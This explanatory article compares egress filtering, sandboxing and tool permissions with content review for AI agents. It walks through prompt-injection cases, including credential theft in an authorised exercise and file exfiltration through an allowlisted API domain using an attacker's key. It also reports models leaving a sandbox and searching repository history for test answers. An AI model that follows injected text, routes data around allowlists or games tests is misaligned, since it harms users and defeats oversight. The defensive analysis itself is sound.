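# Restricting what AI agents can connect to, compared with reviewing what they say

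## What is the difference between limiting an agent's connections and reviewing its words?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, execute code and act on other computer systems. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, but an agent's text can delete a file, send an email or start a server. Organisations that deploy agents have two broad ways of preventing damage. With connection limits, software outside the model restricts what an agent can reach or call. With content review, a person, a filter or another model judges what an agent reads, reasons, writes or proposes to do. For example, a company uses a connection limit when it blocks an agent from the whole internet except two named sites, and content review when it has a second model read each command before it runs.

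Most deployments both limit an agent's connections and review its words, but the two methods fail in different ways. Limiting connections restricts what the agent can do, whatever the model generates. Reviewing its words requires a judgment about whether they are harmful, which can be wrong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account of the company's own agents, draws the same distinction between supervising what an agent does and supervising what it is able to do.

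### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". One example is a coding assistant at a software company. It reads web pages, holds a copy of the company's private repository (its source code), has a key to the company's cloud account, and installs packages (code that programmers publish for others to use). A developer asks it to move the payment module to the new version of a library and get the tests passing.

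The software around the model, called the runtime, combines this request with standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends the text to the model. The model generates the next step. If that step is a tool call, a structured request such as "fetch this page", the runtime carries it out and appends the result to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this cycle into six steps, of which retrieval from a database and written reasoning are optional. The coding assistant might fetch the library's upgrade notes, open some files, install the new package, run the tests, read the errors and try again. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

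The model only produces text, and the runtime does everything else. A control can therefore go wherever text passes between the model and the runtime, or between the runtime and the outside world.

| Point in the loop | In the example | Connection limit | Content review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request arrives | The developer types the task | Only named staff accounts can start the agent | A filter screens the request |
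| The model reasons | It writes out a plan | None, since reasoning alone reaches nothing | A monitor reads the plan |
| The model proposes a tool call | "Install this package" | A rule refuses tools or arguments outside a permitted set | A person or a second model approves or rejects the call |
| The runtime executes the call | The package's code runs | A sandbox confines files and processes; egress filtering confines outbound network traffic | A scanner inspects outgoing traffic for secrets |
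| The result comes back | Text from a web page joins the context | A list of permitted sites narrows where text can come from | A filter looks for hidden instructions |
| The agent delivers its work | It submits a code change | The agent can write to a draft but not to the live product | A colleague reads the change |

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, say the check belongs at the tool call, where the runtime can test each attempted access separately. A broad credential issued at the start would let every attempt through. The Australian Signals Directorate's official guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends placing controls more widely, at every point where information enters or leaves the system.

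The table does not include standing instructions such as "never send the cloud key outside the company." Pirch and colleagues point out that such text only guides the model, and that later text can override it. No software enforces the instruction, and nobody judges the result.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic classifies risks by their origin. One category is user misuse, in which someone directs the agent to do harm, through malice or carelessness. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

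Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox to finish a task and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. The company believes more capable models make fewer mistakes but find more routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, collected all the computer's variables instead, and leaked live passwords.

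The remaining source is outside attackers, who work through the tools, files and networks that the agent uses. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes hidden text on a Microsoft development platform that could steer coding agents into accessing sensitive data with the developer's own permissions.

The US government gives a similar list in its request for information on agent security, published in the Federal Register (2026): adversarial attacks on models, planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a reply to that request, adds failures that involve no attacker, such as a recovery routine that repeats an action after circumstances have changed.

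Real events can fit more than one of these categories. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, in an authorised exercise, persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker was outside the session, but the instruction came from the employee and the model followed it. Anthropic's reviewing classifiers rely on what the user appears to want, so they had nothing unusual to detect. The company concluded that only limits on network and file access would have stopped the attack. The 24 in 25 result applies to this one prompt and is not a general success rate for such attacks.

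Anthropic also splits risk into the likelihood of a failure and the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do if it failed or if someone took it over. Better training and review lower the likelihood. Every new permission increases the blast radius, and limiting connections is the direct way to cap it. The coding assistant's blast radius includes everything its cloud key opens. Replacing that key with one that can only read a test server shrinks the blast radius immediately, whether the developer, the model or a stranger causes the problem.

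### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. For example, the upgrade notes that the coding assistant fetches might contain a sentence telling AI assistants to send a configuration file to some address. In direct prompt injection, the instructions come in through the user's own input, as they did in Anthropic's exercise.

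Prompt injection exploits the way language models take in text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack in which text typed into a web form ran as a command in the site's database. Programmers fixed that by giving the database its command and its data separately, so that the data could never run. David C argues that no such fix works for a language model, which only predicts the next token (a fragment of a word) from all the text so far. If a job applicant hides "approve this CV for interview" in a CV, the model receives that sentence in the same stream as the recruiter's request. Developers can mark off the untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C thinks the problem may never go away entirely.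 He therefore advises designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards that constrain the system's actions than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a phrase that goes back to Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at the computing company Tymshare. A compiler there, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. A user told the compiler to put its debugging output in that file. The user presumably had no right to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it and the billing records were lost. Hardy explained that "the compiler runs with authority stemming from two sources" and had no way to keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies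 a file and carries the permission to write to it. The compiler would write debugging output only with a token from the user, and a user without access to the billing file would have no token for it.

An agent can be a confused deputy in two ways. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes an agent that uses its legitimate authority for an attacker because of injected content. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), the request comes from a genuine user who lacks the necessary rights, such as an employee who asks for everyone's salaries. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of party and resource, then (employee, salary database) is not in *R* but (agent, salary database) is, so an agent that answers lets the employee use its own access. Hardy's compiler could be repaired because its two authorities came from distinguishable places, but a language model receives the developer's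 request and the stranger's web page as one text. David C therefore tells designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text effectively has direct access to the tools.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent that reads hostile text can leak secrets if it also has access to private data and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison (2025) describes this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The coding assistant has all three elements: it holds the repository and the cloud key, reads web pages and packages that strangers wrote, and can send network requests.

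A single tool can give an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison cites a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that let an agent read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and propose code changes in a way that exposed the private material. He lists more than a dozen products with flaws of this general kind between 2023 and 2025, and reports that vendors usually fixed them by closing the outgoing path. This fix limits the agent's connections, and it worked without making the model any better at recognising an attack. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three capabilities together.

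The trifecta tests only for theft. An agent with no outward connection can still wipe a disk or destroy the logs, as the patching agent did.

### What is possible and what looks harmful

Limits differ most clearly from review when they are defined exactly. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor outside the model that checks each proposed action against a grant derived from the user's task. The grant lists permitted operations *O*, destinations *S* and data labels *L*. The monitor allows operation *o* on data with labels *l* towards destination *s* only if *o* ∈ *O*, *s* ∈ *S* and *l* ⊆ *L*, and the agent holds a live grant for that purpose. When the researchers fed injected instructions to two openly available models, the models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every one. The perfect score is partly due to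 the test, in which each attack needed something outside the grant, but it shows that a limit can hold even when the model is almost completely fooled.

Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent a leak to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. Suppose the coding assistant may post comments on a public project. A helpful comment and a comment containing the cloud key can involve the same operation, label and destination, so the monitor must allow both or refuse both. Telling them apart requires reviewing their content.

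### Borderline cases

Some controls that block actions are still a form of content review. Anthropic's coding agent has an "auto mode", in which a classifier model decides whether a proposed command may run. It can block an action, as a limit does, but it is content review because it works by judging the command, and about 17% of overeager actions get past it. Anthropic presents it as one layer inside a sandbox. Willison noted in 2026 that auto mode had become the default for the Pro, Max and Team plans, so the distinction has some practical importance. A developer who clicks "approve" on each command is also doing content review.

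A coded rule on a tool's arguments is a connection limit, even though it reads the agent's words. For example, if the runtime blocks the installation of any package whose name is not on an approved list, it only compares the agent's words with that list, so persuasive wording makes no difference. The data labels in DelegateGuard also count as part of a limit, because the connector that supplies the data assigns them based on where the data came from, and the monitor never infers them from the text.

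Data loss prevention (DLP), the inspection of outgoing traffic for sensitive material, is a form of content review, though it can look like a limit on connections. It often runs on the same proxy, the intermediary through which traffic must pass, that enforces the list of permitted sites, and it may use patterns as rigid as any coded rule. But those patterns are used to judge whether the material is sensitive, and they can miss a secret in an unfamiliar format.

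## How does egress filtering work, and what does an allowlist really permit?

Egress filtering controls the outbound network connections from an agent's environment. Most filters use a proxy to check each connection against an allowlist of permitted destinations and refuse everything else. A company could limit a coding assistant to the sites it needs, such as the registry that hosts its packages. The filter determines which sites the agent can contact, but a single site may offer many functions to millions of account holders. In January 2026, a security company showed files leaving an Anthropic product through Anthropic's own domain, which was on the allowlist.

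### Removing the direct route

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an optional sandbox for shell commands, the typed instructions that an operating system carries out. Once a developer turns it on, the agent's commands start inside the sandbox, and so do any programs that those commands launch. Anthropic's documentation describes what happens when one of them tries to reach the internet:

1. The operating system takes away the command's direct network access. On Linux the command gets a separate network with no connection to the real one. On macOS a built-in framework blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.
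2. Claude Code runs the proxy on the same machine but outside the sandbox, and sets standard variables that tell programs to send their traffic there.
3. The proxy compares the hostname of each connection, such as pypi.org, with lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty.
4. The proxy connects, refuses, or waits for a decision.

Claude Code always blocks a denied host. For a host on neither the allowlist nor the denylist, the outcome depends on the settings. Claude Code normally asks the developer, who can permit the host for the rest of the session or permanently. A strict setting refuses unlisted hosts without asking. In auto mode, the agent names the hosts each command needs, a classifier model reviews them together with the command, and an approval lasts only while that command runs. In the mode that skips permission prompts, unlisted hosts get through unless the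 strict setting is on.

When a tool asks the user to approve a connection, the connection limit becomes a content review for that one request. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's red team, makes egress controls mandatory but warns against remembering approvals, because one legitimate approval can allow later abuse. Claude Code follows that advice when it asks for approval of each command, but not when an approval lasts the whole session.

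NVIDIA objects to checking an agent's tool calls instead of restricting its network access, because the runtime can inspect a call before it runs but can't track what happens once the call has started another program. When the coding assistant installs a package, for example, code written by strangers runs on the developer's machine and can open its own connections. Imam (2026) similarly argues in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* that, in a company's own software, a destination check inside one piece of code helps only when a request passes through that code.

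Removing the direct route also stops programs that ignore the proxy settings from accidentally bypassing the filter. According to Anthropic's guide to secure deployment, the built-in fetch function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores these settings by default. With that default, its requests fail in the sandbox. Most database drivers fail this way too, even when the database is on the allowlist, so closing this gap also blocks some permitted connections.

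All of this assumes that the software does block network access. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in an early version of the package that Claude Code's sandbox runs on. When the policy listed no allowed domains, which should be the strictest setting, the package did not properly enforce the network restriction. Anthropic has since patched the bug.

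### Three sets of defaults

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Even when it is turned on, commands run without it if a required component is missing, unless an administrator has configured the program to exit. A command that fails inside the sandbox can also be rerun outside it, usually after the developer or the classifier approves, though an administrator can disable these reruns.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has network access off by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that turning on network access alone gives commands unrestricted access, because the filtering proxy is a separate feature that is also off by default. When both are on, an empty allowlist permits no outside destinations, and a rule that denies a host overrides one that allows it.

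In the cloud version of Codex, setup scripts run with full internet access so that they can install packages. Codex then removes any secrets configured for setup and starts the agent, which has no internet access unless the owner allows it. The owner can choose domains one by one, permit all domains, or use a preset list. The preset in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* has about 70 domains, including github.com, google.com and azure.com.

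Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and hosting agents, added egress rules for hosted agents in September 2026 as a preview not yet intended for production use. An administrator writes hostname rules, picks a default action for everything else, and attaches the policy to the agent. Imam gives the example of an invoice agent that needs only a finance service and a vendor service. Administrators can run the policy in audit mode to observe calls before enforcing it. Traffic that Foundry needs is permitted separately, so setting the default action to "deny" does not block every connection.

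Foundry customers can also set limits at the network level. Microsoft offers a managed virtual network whose isolation mode governs all of the agents' outbound traffic. If customers use their own network, a hosted agent's own traffic leaves directly through it, while tool calls go through a proxy, according to Microsoft's networking guide. Outbound rules for this setup have to cover both routes.

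Codex therefore blocks network access by default, while someone has to turn on the filters in Claude Code and Foundry. None of the defaults covers everything an agent does. Claude Code's domain list does not apply to its web-fetching tool, and OpenAI's *Permissions* notes that app connectors and browser control in Codex have separate rules.

### What the proxy can see

Filters match hostnames because IP addresses change too often. Services such as GitHub and the package registries PyPI and npm use large, shifting ranges of addresses, and Microsoft warns that an outdated address list breaks the agent.

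A hostname is also nearly all that an ordinary proxy can read. Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind addresses that begin with "https". A program tells the proxy which host it wants, the proxy opens a tunnel to that host, and encrypted data passes through. Three things stay hidden inside the tunnel:

- the path, which is the part of the address that picks out a page or function on the site
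- the method, which separates fetching something (GET) from sending something (POST)
- the identity, usually a key or token that tells the site whose account is making the request

By default, Claude Code's proxy and the one in Docker's agent sandboxes restrict domains without inspecting content. They rely on the hostname that the program inside the sandbox declares. Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to exploit this to reach hosts outside the allowlist, and advises anyone who needs a stronger guarantee to use a proxy that decrypts traffic.

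Such a proxy decrypts each request, checks it, encrypts it again and sends it on. According to Anthropic's guide, the proxy must run outside the agent's container, the agent's environment must trust the proxy's security certificate, and traffic must go through the proxy. Managing certificates adds work, and some programs reject the proxy's certificate.

Microsoft's *Control egress* describes sandboxes in the Azure cloud whose filtering depends on which of three inspection levels is set. Full inspection supports a default of "deny" and rules on paths and methods. It also blocks all traffic other than web requests, except lookups through Azure's own name service. Partial inspection can rewrite requests to selected sites but does not support deny rules. With inspection off, traffic skips the policy, so a list marked "deny by default" would block nothing.

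A proxy that decrypts traffic can also hold the agent's credentials and add them to outgoing requests, so that the agent never has them. Claude Code has an experimental version in which commands receive a placeholder and the proxy substitutes the real key only for approved hosts. If the company set up the coding assistant this way, its cloud key would stay out of the sandbox, and an injected instruction could not make the agent copy it. The agent could still make requests that use the key, so the key's permissions would matter as much as before.

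### Name lookups and redirects

Before a program can connect to a hostname, a name server has to translate the name into a numerical address. The lookup request also leaves the machine, and the name in it can carry data. *Claude Code*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, reports a 2025 flaw that let data leave a developer's machine through these lookups. A filter that monitors only web traffic would not detect this. If the sandbox has no network access, lookups from inside it fail, and the proxy looks up a host only after confirming that it is on the allowlist. Where a sandbox does need to make its own lookups, NVIDIA recommends restricting them to designated, trusted servers.

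The address a lookup returns also needs checking, because whoever controls an allowed domain could point it at a machine inside the company's own network. Claude Code's proxy refuses an allowed name if it resolves only to local addresses. Local addresses include the metadata address, where a cloud server gets details about itself and often temporary credentials. This check is fairly new, and earlier versions connected to whatever address came back. The proxy still connects if an allowed name resolves to an ordinary private network address, since companies have internal sites that agents need.

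OpenAI describes the equivalent check in Codex as best effort, because a domain name might resolve to a public address when Codex checks it and to a private one when the connection opens. Closing that gap completely would require connecting to the same address that was checked, so OpenAI advises anyone who expects hostile name servers to add controls lower in the network.

Redirects raise a similar problem. A website can answer a request with a different address to try, and most programs follow it automatically. A check on only the first address would approve the documentation site and miss the redirect. A proxy that all traffic passes through can handle this, because the program opens a new connection to follow the redirect and the proxy checks the new hostname.

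Some permitted services will fetch a second page on request, for instance to import a file from a web address. That connection starts on the service's computers, so the company's proxy can neither see nor block it. Anthropic's guide therefore tells operators to make sure that an agent cannot use an allowed domain to trigger other network requests.

### The coding assistant's requests

Suppose the company's allowlist for the coding assistant has three destinations: the new library's documentation site, the package registry, and github.com, where the company keeps its private repository. The filter matches hostnames without decrypting traffic, and it blocks anything unlisted without prompting anyone for approval.

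| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the upgrade notes | Allowed | The documentation site is on the list |
| Download the new package | Allowed | The registry is on the list |
| Code in the package contacts an unknown server | Refused | The code runs inside the sandbox, and the server is not on the list |
| The documentation site redirects to a file-sharing site | Refused | The redirect opens a new connection to an unlisted host |
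| A listed name resolves to the metadata address | Refused | The proxy checks the address as well as the name |
| A database driver connects straight to a test database | Fails | The driver ignores the proxy, and no direct route exists |
| Send the finished code to the company's repository on GitHub | Allowed | GitHub is on the list |
| Send the same code to a stranger's repository on GitHub | Allowed | The hostname is identical, and the proxy cannot see the repository or the account |

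The filter works well against the unknown server, where a simple attack would try to send stolen data, but it cannot tell the last two requests apart. Anthropic gives github.com as its example of a broad domain that can create a path for exfiltration, yet a coding agent is not much use without a code host. In 2025, Willison described the default allowlist for Claude's code-execution tool, which included github.com, package registries and Anthropic's own api.anthropic.com.

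### The Claude Cowork disclosure

Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for general office work. At launch, it ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, with access only to the folder the user had shared. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. An allowlist limited outbound traffic to a few domains. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the allowlist was meant to stop injected instructions from sending data out. The list had to include api.anthropic.com because the product cannot work without calling Anthropic's models.

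Two days after the launch, the security company PromptArmor published a demonstration titled *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In it, a user shares a folder of confidential property documents, adds a file found online, and asks Cowork to analyse the folder. The added file contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent follows the instructions and uploads a loan estimate through Anthropic's file service, using the attacker's key. The proxy checks the destination, finds api.anthropic.com on the allowlist, and lets the request through. The document, which includes financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, arrives in the attacker's account without Cowork ever asking the user for approval.

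PromptArmor ran this against Haiku, a small model. In a second test, Opus 4.5, a larger model with better resistance to injection, sent customer records out by the same route. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so the tests show that both models could send data out this way, but not how often they would.

Rehberger had reported this route in Claude's code-execution tool before Cowork existed, in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. SecurityWeek noted at the time that the attack needed network access, which was on by default in some plans. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged Rehberger's report but did not fix the problem, so Cowork inherited it. Anthropic had told Cowork's users to keep sensitive files away from it and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people with no technical background to let Cowork organise their desktops.

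Anthropic later wrote in its own account, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Nobody breached the virtual machine, and the proxy applied its rule correctly, but the rule was too weak. Anthropic counts the custom proxy as the component that failed. It adds that defences in the model could not have helped because there was nothing unusual for them to catch. That seems right for the phishing exercise, where an employee typed the instruction, but it is less convincing here, because a scanner could at least look for a document with concealed text and somebody else's key.

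Anthropic had treated its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now regards each entry as a grant of capabilities, because an attacker could exploit any function that an agent can reach through a listed domain. For example, by permitting api.anthropic.com, the company had permitted uploads to any Anthropic account.

To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy that decrypts traffic to its API, the interface programs use to access its services. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for that session, so it rejects a key that arrived in a document. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses.

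This proxy runs inside the virtual machine, although Anthropic generally recommends placing one outside the boundary around the agent. The company explains that a request's origin can be identified only inside the virtual machine, since a Cowork request looks like any other customer's when it reaches Anthropic's servers. The drawback is presumably that the check sits closer to the code it restricts and relies more on the virtual machine's internal defences.

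### What one entry on the list permits

A hostname allowlist permits the use of every function on each listed host, with any account that can receive data there. Data can leak if even one listed host has a function that accepts text or files and an account that an outsider can read.

For a documentation site that only serves pages, *F*(*h*) contains little that accepts data. An internal company server may accept uploads, but only colleagues can read them. GitHub accepts code, comments and bug reports, and anyone can open an account. A list of thirty documentation sites could therefore restrict an agent much more than a list containing only GitHub. Email services, shared documents, cloud storage, issue trackers and web forms can also carry data out without a security flaw. An allowlist can also come to permit more without being changed, because a permitted service may add an upload feature.

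OpenAI's preset list consists of sites that developers commonly need, including GitHub, GitLab and SourceForge, all of which let the public publish material. OpenAI states that domain rules do not determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy. With the preset, a developer doesn't have to work out which sites a build requires, but still has to decide which of those sites could receive the company's code.

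### Rules on methods, paths and identity

Once a proxy can decrypt traffic, its owner can allow some requests to a host and refuse others. The simplest rule is to restrict the HTTP methods an agent can use. Codex's cloud version, for example, can limit an agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant for retrieving information. This blocks ordinary uploads and suits an agent that only has to read documentation and download packages. Data can still leave, however, because the address in a GET request can contain text. The rule also does not work for agents that have to send data. Cowork has to send text to Anthropic's models, and the coding assistant has to submit its code.

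Rules on paths are more selective. In Azure's sandboxes, a rule can combine a host with a path and a set of methods, and the first rule that matches a request applies. The company could let the coding assistant write only to addresses under its own repository, which would stop the push to a stranger's repository. But a path rule works only if the path identifies who will receive the data. It did not in the Cowork attack, because every customer uploads to the same path and the key alone determined whose account received the file.

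Cowork therefore needed a rule on identity. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a design for the web version of Claude Code that goes further. The sandbox contains only a limited credential for git, the standard tool for tracking and sharing code. When the agent submits its work, a proxy outside the sandbox verifies that credential, checks the repository and confirms that the agent is writing to the branch, or working copy, set for the task. The proxy attaches the real GitHub credential and forwards the request only after these checks pass. This design would change the last row of the coding assistant's table to "refused".

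Each such rule has to be built for a particular service. The git proxy has to parse git traffic, and a company that permits ten services may need ten different checks, which it must keep correct as the services change. The checking software is often custom-built, the kind Anthropic found least dependable in its own products.

A leak can satisfy every rule in an allowlist. If the coding assistant may post public comments from the company's GitHub account, a comment that includes private source code uses a permitted host, method, path and identity. Tran-Truong and colleagues' proof implies that only the content distinguishes this comment from a harmless one. The company can keep the cloud key out of such comments by keeping it out of the sandbox, but the assistant has to read the source code to change it. To guard against this leak, the company could withdraw the permission to post in public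 or have a person or a program read each comment first.

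## How do tool permissions limit what an agent can do with the connections it has?

A tool permission is a rule about which tools an agent may call, with which arguments and on whose authority. If an allowlist lets an agent reach GitHub, tool permissions determine whether it can only read bug reports there or also publish code. The simplest permission removes a tool altogether. The most elaborate systems record where each piece of data came from and check that record before every call. In benchmark tests, these systems have blocked every injected action that broke their policies, but their agents completed far fewer tasks.

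### Least privilege and capabilities

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting shared computers. One is least privilege, which means that each user and program should have only the access its job requires. This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. Another is fail-safe defaults, which means that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. An allowlist follows fail-safe defaults, but it can still violate least privilege if it permits more access than the job requires.

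To update the payment module, the coding assistant has to read the repository, edit one folder and run the tests. It doesn't need a cloud key that gives access to the live servers. Many agents run under the account of whoever launched them, which gives them far more access than their task requires. Some also protect that access badly. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents and found that all four control file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. A fault in handling a hostile message could therefore disable the file access controls.

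Hardy's capability is a token that both names a file and grants its use. Saltzer and Schroeder call this "an unforgeable ticket". The cloud key also works for whoever holds it, but it gives access to everything in the account, and anyone who sees its text can copy it.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies capabilities to agents. In the paper's system, ELBA, the agent acts by writing short programs, and a type checker rejects any program that uses a value in a forbidden way. The file tools accept only a special token, which the agent cannot create from text. An agent with a token for one folder can narrow it to a subfolder and give the narrower token to a sub-agent, but neither agent can widen its token. If an injected instruction names a password file elsewhere on the machine, the agent cannot open the file with only its name.

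Many coding agents instead compare the text of each shell command with a list of patterns, which is harder to get right. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 fault in which Claude Code checked only the first of several chained commands against its rules.

### Four levels of restriction

| Restriction | Example for the coding assistant | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool | It has no email tool | Send data through any other tool that accepts it |
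| Make the tool read-only | It can query the customer database but not change it | Copy customer records into another tool |
| Restrict the arguments | It can submit code only to one branch of the company's repository | Submit harmful code to that branch |
| Check where the data came from | It can submit code only if no web page influenced the decision | Make a mistake based on trusted information |

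Removing tools works best when the task clearly doesn't need them. AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging, includes a defence called Tool Filter. It has a model choose the tools for a task at the start and removes the rest. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) found that Tool Filter reduced successful prompt injections from 152 to 20. Tool Filter cannot stop an attack that uses a tool the task requires.

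Read-only access prevents an agent from damaging the data itself. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent far more widely when the agent can only read a database than when it can write to the live one. Other useful settings fall between these two. Claude Cowork, for example, can mount a folder as read-only, readable and writable, or readable and writable without permission to delete. A no-delete rule on the log folder would have stopped the patching agent from deleting the firewall logs. None of these settings prevents theft, which only requires reading.

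Rules on arguments are more precise. *Progent* (2025) introduces a policy language that lets developers allow or block tool calls based on their arguments and specify what happens after a call is blocked. For instance, a rule could allow payments only to listed accounts. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while Tool Filter let more attacks through and blocked more legitimate work.

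*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when writing permission rules by hand. Progent can have a model write and update the rules for each request, but the defence then depends on that model ignoring malicious instructions in tool results. Software enforces the finished rules exactly, even if an attacker influenced them.

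### Separating the plan from the data

An argument rule cannot distinguish an address the user typed from the same kind of address on a hostile web page. Restrictions based on where data came from are meant to make that distinction. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) justifies them on the grounds that unsafe behaviour can come from "influence, not content alone".

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced one such system, CaMeL, which builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how its parts work together. A planner model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program before any untrusted material arrives. A quarantined model extracts particular facts from the untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter,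 which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

Their example plan has three steps: read the messages in a channel, have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and send Bob a message. An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a step to the plan. But the post could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the message would then go to the attacker.

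CaMeL therefore also labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers. It calls these labels "capabilities", although they describe data, unlike Hardy's tickets. Before each call, a policy function checks the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would stop the message because the address came from the channel, even if the address really were Bob's.

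CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it, so much of a plan can run before it fails. CaMeLoT also checks the whole plan before any tool runs. For example, if a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeLoT can detect a path through the plan that skips the approval and send the plan back to the planner for repair.

### How the labels work

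FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses similar labels but lets the planner choose its next step as results come in. Each label records the data's integrity, as *T* for trusted or *U* for untrusted, and its confidentiality, as the set *S* of people who may read it.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it:

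(*i*₁, *S*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *S*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂), where *T* ⊔ *U* = *U*

Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early system, ADEPT, that gave each new file the highest security classification found in its inputs. FIDES applies this rule to language models as well. It cannot determine which part of the context influenced a model's answer, so it gives the answer the combined label of the entire context.

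Two policies use these labels. Under the first, a consequential call runs only if the decision to make it and any arguments that matter are trusted. Under the second, data can be sent only if every recipient is in its reader set, the people already allowed to read it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a tool that sends data can run if it satisfies either policy. A user can therefore have the agent email a document to someone outside its reader set, because the decision came from the user, but an injected instruction cannot.

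With these rules alone, reading one web page would make the whole context untrusted and block most further actions. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and giving the planner only the variables' names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. The planner can also open the variable, but this makes the context untrusted.

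The planner can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but FIDES labels it as carrying only one bit of information. A policy can accept it on the grounds that one bit is unlikely to deliver an injected instruction.

### A poisoned web page

Suppose the company runs the coding assistant on a system like FIDES. The system labels web pages as untrusted and the company's files as trusted and readable only by staff. The library's upgrade notes contain a hidden instruction for AI assistants to send a configuration file to an outside address.

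1. The developer's request arrives with a trusted label. The planner calls the tool that fetches the upgrade notes.
2. The runtime stores the page in a variable, so the planner never receives the hidden sentence.
3. The planner has the quarantined model list the functions that the new version renames. If the quarantined model follows the hidden sentence, it still has no tool for sending a file. It can only return a bad list, which the runtime labels untrusted.
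4. The planner edits the payment module using that list. The policy requires a trusted file location but accepts untrusted content, because the edit goes into a draft.
5. The tests run. Their output is untrusted, since it depends on the edit, but the planner can accept a yes-or-no answer on whether they passed.
6. The tests fail, and the planner opens the upgrade notes to find out why. The context is now untrusted and contains the hidden sentence.
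7. The planner follows the sentence and proposes sending the configuration file. The runtime refuses because the decision came from an untrusted context and the recipient is not one of the file's permitted readers.
8. The planner fixes the code and proposes submitting it. The runtime refuses this as well, unless the developer approves.

The configuration file is safe even though the attack fooled the model. But the attacker may have influenced the draft in step 4, so someone still has to review the code. The test run in step 5 also executes that code. The sandbox and egress filter have to contain it, because Costa and colleagues assume that tools are trustworthy, and their labels do not track what a program does internally.

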